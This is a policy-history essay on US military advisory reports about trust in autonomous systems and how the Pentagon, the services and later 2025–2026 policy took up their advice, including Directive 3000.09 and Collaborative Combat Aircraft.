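Some of the group's other remedies work at run time. A simulator on board a robot can try out each command and block any that would break the rules. The Navy's Aegis combat system had an extra processor that let operators see the effect of a new function before it went live. The same kind of processor can record inputs and decisions for later analysis, like an aircraft's black box.

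Other proposals create their own problems. The group thought it useful to transfer data between copies of a learning program, which would ease Endsley's worry about inconsistency but could also spread a bad lesson through a whole fleet. It also wanted software that engineers could upgrade without retesting the entire system, but this is safe only if the parts don't affect one another in unexpected ways, which is hard to guarantee when one part learns from another's output.

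The group also proposed giving operators a history of a machine's training, comparable to a soldier's service record and rank. People trust colleagues on that basis, but a service record is informative partly because people have a fair idea of how other people think. The first barrier the group listed was that a machine's reasoning "may take a strikingly different path", so its training history may be less informative.

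### Roff and Danks's objection

Heather Roff, then at Arizona State University, and David Danks of Carnegie Mellon University argued that the Air Force had misunderstood the trust that soldiers need. In the slides for their talk *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they used the 2015 Air Force report as their example under the heading "How not to think about trust".

Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, distinguish two kinds of trust. Soldiers have "thin" trust in equipment when they know what it will do in familiar conditions. They have "thick" trust in one another when they also know why a comrade acts, which helps them anticipate what the comrade will do in situations new to them both. Roff and Danks argue that a truly autonomous weapon won't be predictable enough for thin trust in the changing conditions of war. Soldiers would have to understand its values, beliefs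 and dispositions, and present methods of buying weapons and training soldiers give them no way to do so. The slides draw the paradoxical conclusion that more autonomy leads to less trust, at least for near-future weapons.

The objection exposes a tension in *Autonomous Horizons*. Endsley based trust on how well a system performs particular tasks in particular situations, yet she expected autonomy to cope with situations its designers had not foreseen, where it would have no record of performance. Her design advice holds up better than her definition, because she also wanted machines that explain their reasoning, break down problems as people do and train alongside airmen. Roff and Danks also propose joint training, along with a specialist handler for each weapon and a development process that helps everyone understand it. They discuss only weapons that select and attack targets without an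 operator, whereas Endsley's report covers everything from logistics to cyber defense and leaves decisions to use force to people.

The best reply is that soldiers can rely on something without understanding how it thinks. According to *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, calling a weapon reliable in general makes little sense, because reliability depends on the task, the setting and the user. A rifle that works in a forest may jam in a desert, though less often if a trained marine keeps the sand out. Combat dogs and human soldiers are opaque, but both can be highly reliable.

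Roff and Danks modeled their specialist handler on the people who work with military animals, so the comparison with dogs narrows the disagreement. Both sides accept that long experience with a particular system can support trust. But a software update can change a machine overnight, so a handler's experience of it can go out of date much faster than experience of a dog.

*Reliability Standards* also describes missiles that home in on the strongest radio source in view. They generally can't tell a civilian transmitter from a military radar, but their behavior is predictable, so a competent user knows where not to fire them. This works because the user chooses the setting. Predictability of this kind is less reassuring in a machine that makes its own plans and may move into a setting the user did not choose.

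In a later interview, Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks said that engineers were very good at building systems that are reliable in particular contexts, but not necessarily at building ones that recognize when the context has changed. If he is right, the 2016 group's run-time checks depend on something that machines tend to do poorly.

### Does transparency improve calibration?

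The case for transparency depends on the widespread assumption that people who know more about a machine will trust it more appropriately. *Principles into Practice*, a British guide to military AI ethics that cites Roff and Danks, calls transparency crucial for interpersonal trust. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, describes a boom in research on making AI systems easier to understand.

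An experiment funded by the Air Force partly supports the assumption. In Shaw (2022), *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, 161 students each supervised four simulated drones. Software labeled the vehicles in the drones' photographs as friendly or enemy, and the students could either accept the label or look at the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. The labels were always right for three of the drones. For the fourth, they were always right for some students and right only 70% of the time for the others. Students in two of the four experimental conditions received the accuracy rates in advance and feedback after each response.

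Without that information, one bad drone damaged trust in the good ones. Students gave all four drones similar trust ratings and checked them about equally often. Those who had the information rated the unreliable drone lower than the others, so their trust was better calibrated, but their performance hardly improved. Shaw concluded that even perfect knowledge of a system's performance may not stop people from judging a group of machines as a whole.

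The students had an advantage over a real crew because they knew the true accuracy rates, which no one can know for a machine in a new situation or under attack. The experiment also combined advance information with feedback, so it can't show which of them helped. It tested the effect of knowing how often a machine is right, whereas Endsley and the 2016 group also wanted the machine to explain its decisions. An explanation might help a supervisor spot an error in a new situation, but it might also make a wrong answer more convincing.

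In the same research program, Shaw found that improving the "social relationship" between people and autonomous systems could lead to better performance. This finding complicates Endsley's warning against humanlike machines but does not refute it, because people can work better with a machine and still overestimate it. Trust ratings, calibration and performance can evidently change independently, which supports Endsley's separate advice to test decision software by the results the person and machine achieve together.

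## What did the Pentagon and the services do with the advice?

The 2012 DSB report had the clearest effect of the three, on research rather than on weapons or policy. A citation in a later document shows that someone at least used the report. Shared ideas are weaker evidence of influence, because they may have come from elsewhere, especially in a field where the same people sat on several panels, and a later date alone is almost no evidence.

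### The research program

The Autonomy Community of Interest coordinates research on autonomy across the services and defense agencies. Its head, Jon Bornstein, briefed industry on its plans in March 2015. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) began with the 2012 DSB report's definition of autonomy, its three-part framework, and its advice to keep autonomy software separate from the vehicle and to develop new testing methods.

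The community's four areas of work matched those in which the DSB had asked for a coordinated program: machine perception and reasoning, interaction between people and machines, teams of machines, and testing. In 2016 slides for the Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist, Zacharias said the DSB's list had "driven" the community's. He had an interest in showing that the department listened, but the match is clear without his statement. This link has stronger evidence than any other between the reports and later events.

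Funding was uneven across the areas on the list. Of the $149 million for autonomy research in the 2015 budget, about $73 million was for interaction between people and machines and only $9 million was for testing, although the task force had complained that the services were fielding systems without formal tests. The work on interaction included studies of complacency and suspicion, and a field study of the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system.

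Bornstein's goals for that work were calibrated trust, shared perception and machines that let people understand what the machines are doing and why. These goals would also summarize "Autonomous Horizons" well, but Endsley's report can't have been their source, because Bornstein presented them three months before it came out. The Air Force Research Laboratory, whose staff helped to lead the community, had published a similar list in 2014.

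### The Third Offset

On 14 December 2015 Robert Work, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, described the "Third Offset" in a speech as a plan to preserve the US military's technological lead over Russia and China. The first two offsets had relied on tactical nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and on stealth and precision weapons from the 1970s. Work named five building blocks for the third: learning systems, human-machine collaboration, wearable electronics and other aids, combat teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and networked semi-autonomous weapons.

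The DSB had not yet released its second study when Zacharias told his 2016 audience that they could "infer some conclusions" from Work's speech. Zacharias had served on the study, so his reading is worth more than an outsider's guess. But the speech matches the study only loosely. Work's examples included exoskeletons and the F-35 pilot's helmet, which displays a view in every direction. Neither composes and selects its own course of action, as the DSB's definition of autonomy requires.

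The Pentagon also launched the study and Work's strategy in the same month, November 2014. Work may have drawn on the study, the study group may have drawn on Work, or both may have followed the same instructions from above. When the DSB released its report, C4ISRNET connected its passages on human-machine teams with Work's strategy, but the resemblance doesn't show which explanation is right. The DSB group had recommended experiments and prototypes instead of major new programs because budgets were tight. This was sensible, but it left no large program that anyone could trace to the study.

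### Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary, issued Directive 3000.09, the department's main policy on autonomous weapons, in November 2012, four months after the first DSB report. The Federation of American Scientists' *Weapons Autonomy* mentioned the two together at the time, but the directive should not be credited to the DSB, because they addressed different problems. The DSB wanted the department to use autonomy "more aggressively", while Carter's directive was meant to prevent "unintended engagements", in which a malfunction, jamming or some surprise on the battlefield causes a weapon to hit something its operators did not mean to attack.

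The 2015 and 2016 reports both treated the directive as existing policy. The 2016 group pointed out that the directive doesn't ban lethal autonomous weapons but requires a much stricter review before anyone develops them.

The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), dates from January 2023 and requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", along with rigorous verification and realistic testing. Officials gave two explanations for the revision. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, attributed it to new technology, a reorganized department and a changed security environment, and added that the core was the same. Michael Horowitz, who directed the office for emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that the department has to reissue, update or cancel its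 directives every ten years, and that "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy" had driven the release, according to Breaking Defense. Neither explanation includes the advisory reports among the reasons.

### The Way Forward and the National Academies

Endsley's ideas spread mainly through her and her successor, Zacharias. He and staff at the Air Force's research laboratory and graduate school wrote most of the second volume of "Autonomous Horizons", which the Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist published as *The Way Forward* in March 2019. Zacharias had left office the year before, and the views in the volume were officially his own.

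Zacharias cited Endsley's 2015 work for his list of autonomy's benefits, such as reacting faster and working where communications fail. He also kept situation awareness, for both the person and the machine, as one of four "tenets of trust". The others were transparency or "cognitive congruence" (a machine that breaks down a problem much as a person would), natural interaction, and joint training. He credited the DSB's 2016 report for the distinction between autonomy "at rest" and "in motion".

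His 2016 slides already showed this combination. The barriers to trust he listed closely resembled the DSB's, and most of his remedies were Endsley's. One slide on trust carried the DSB's name, months before the DSB published its study.

*The Way Forward*, however, departs from Endsley on human control. She advised automating only where necessary, and her flexible autonomy usually left the airman in charge. In 2016 Zacharias still wrote of a "human in ultimate control", but by 2019 he wanted a machine that could change its task, its method and its place in the team, acting as a "subordinate, peer, or supervisory" partner to people or other machines.

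Zacharias also recommended an Autonomy Capabilities Team within the Air Force Research Laboratory, and the laboratory set one up. This concrete result is less impressive than it looks, because the laboratory's own staff had helped write the recommendation.

Endsley later chaired the National Academies committee that produced *Human-AI Teaming: State-of-the-Art and Research Needs* (2021) for the same laboratory. The committee saw value in treating people and AI as a team but insisted that people should be in charge, for both practical and ethical reasons. Its report covered situation awareness, transparency, trust and training, and set out 57 research objectives. Because Endsley led this study too, and for the same client, it is good evidence that the Air Force still wanted her advice but weak evidence that anyone had independently confirmed it. The long list of objectives also suggests that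 much of the 2015 report had rested on promising ideas rather than settled findings.

### The Navy and the Army

The Naval Research Advisory Committee published a study, *How Autonomy Can Transform Naval Operations*, in October 2012, too soon after the DSB's report for either to have influenced the other much. The Navy's research at the time focused more on how people could direct large groups of machines than on one operator's trust in one system. According to Bornstein, its program covered swarms and mixed teams of people and vehicles, and included experiments that modeled underwater robots on schools of fish.

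The Army's 2017 *Robotic and Autonomous Systems Strategy* defined autonomy as the level of independence that people grant a system for a given task. Commanders would adjust that level to the mission, the risk and the degree of teaming. The Army also said it would keep a person in or on the loop of all its autonomous systems. Most of this is close to Endsley's views, but these ideas were by then common across the department.

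### Did the department drop levels of autonomy?

Levels of autonomy stayed in use after the 2012 task force asked the department to abandon them, which suggests that its influence on this point was limited. The terms of reference for the DSB's second study, written two years later, suggested "varying levels of autonomy" for different missions. Bornstein opened with the task force's framework and then described machines with adjustable levels of authority. In 2016 slides, Zacharias called for levels that "can shift over time".

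These uses do avoid what the task force considered the worst case, a single level of autonomy for a whole mission. The task force's argument may have helped, or engineers may have found on their own that a single number was useless.

By 2022 the department still had no definition of autonomy that all of it accepted and used, according to *Beyond Pixie Dust*, a Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies study by Penney, Olsen and Deptula. They warned that pilots and engineers meant different things by the word, which could delay programs and produce aircraft that pilots didn't trust. To fix this, they proposed a new set of levels. Levels 1 to 3 are degrees of automation, in which the aircraft follows set rules, while levels 4 and 5 are autonomy, in which it may choose how to carry out a task or leave part of it undone.

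A version of the proposal in Air & Space Forces Magazine compared it to the car industry's scale for self-driving. Penney and colleagues set a level for each function separately. They illustrated this with an imaginary "missile truck", an uncrewed aircraft that carries extra weapons for a fighter pilot.

| Function | Suggested level | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Flying the aircraft | 3, and ideally 5 | Level 5 may be beyond present technology |
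| Navigating and keeping formation | 3 to 5 | Level 4 may be quicker to develop than level 3 |
| Using weapons | At least 1 to 3 | The pilot chooses the weapon, the target and the moment; more automation costs more |
| Working with other aircraft | At least 2 | Higher levels need more processing and live data |

According to the second row, level 4 can be easier to build than level 3. If so, a program manager has no reason to work through the levels in order. The task force had made a similar point ten years earlier.

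Levels have since appeared in draft legislation in a different form. A June 2026 Senate bill text (U.S. Senate, 2026) would have the Secretary sort autonomous weapons and military AI by the level of human judgment needed to limit the risk to life. This is a better use of levels because it bases the amount of human involvement on what could go wrong. But it still needs agreed terms. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* said in the summer of 2026 that people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" weapons.

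### Policy in 2025 and 2026

Pete Hegseth, who became Secretary of Defense in January 2025, has put speed first. In May 2025 he cut the staff of the office that oversees operational testing by about half. In January 2026 he issued an AI strategy that required vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company.

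President Trump signed a memorandum on military and intelligence AI on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for faster adoption but also requires AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which combines two of the DSB's 2016 requirements, observability and directability. Its definition of robustness includes working outside the intended conditions, the opposite of brittleness. The memorandum also orders standard test methods within 120 days and plans for an AI test range. These ideas match the advisory reports well, but they were already common among engineers, so the match is weak evidence of influence.

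The memorandum also addresses a newer concern, which is trust in suppliers. It forbids any arrangement that would let a company disable or degrade a system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. The reports of 2012 to 2016 were mostly about whether people could trust the machine itself.

Trump also gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls this the directive's first fixed revision cycle, although the ten-year rule that Horowitz described was also a kind of cycle. By early December the Pentagon had not publicly announced a new version, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force.

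Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the haste and asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks if the new version compressed testing or left commanders less able to exercise judgment (Gallego 2026). DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that he warned of friendly fire and civilian deaths, and of enemies who might provoke such incidents so that host countries would close their bases to US forces. The 2016 group had also worried about deception, and Gallego added a diplomatic consequence. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June that the Senate's defense bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require reports to Congress on incidents. The bill would also require "appropriate levels of human judgment" in planning attacks, but does not define the phrase.

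### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside fighters under a pilot's direction, will test much of this advice in practice. *The Way Forward* had discussed the idea as the "Loyal Wingman". In line with Endsley's ideas, the plan that Air & Space Forces Magazine described in 2022 put the human flight lead "on the loop" for flying and maneuvering, but required the lead's consent before any aircraft used a weapon.

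General Atomics's version first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's in October. In DARPA's earlier AlphaDogfight contest, an AI pilot beat a human in all five simulated engagements. In 2023 DARPA and the Air Force flew AI software in a modified F-16 against a crewed one, after changing more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over 21 flights. This was the rapid cycle of updates and tests that the 2016 group wanted. But the modified F-16 carried safety pilots who could take over from the software, a safeguard that an uncrewed jet can't have.

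None of these results measures calibrated trust. A pilot directing several uncrewed jets has to judge how far to rely on each while flying another aircraft, perhaps under attack, and a dogfight win does little to show whether pilots can do that. The 2016 group expected machines to support calibrated trust "under defined conditions" fairly soon, but thought it would take much longer before people and machines could predict each other.

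In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that it is due to start operating by 1 October 2027. Its mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers, and to win "the cost exchange" with an enemy. The plan includes new career fields for robotics, which could help with the 2012 task force's complaint that operators learned to use their systems in combat. But the mission statement doesn't mention trust or how people and machines should divide the work.

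Since the 2012 and 2016 reports, the Pentagon has merged the DSB with the Defense Innovation Board, a newer panel with close ties to the technology industry, to form the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board.
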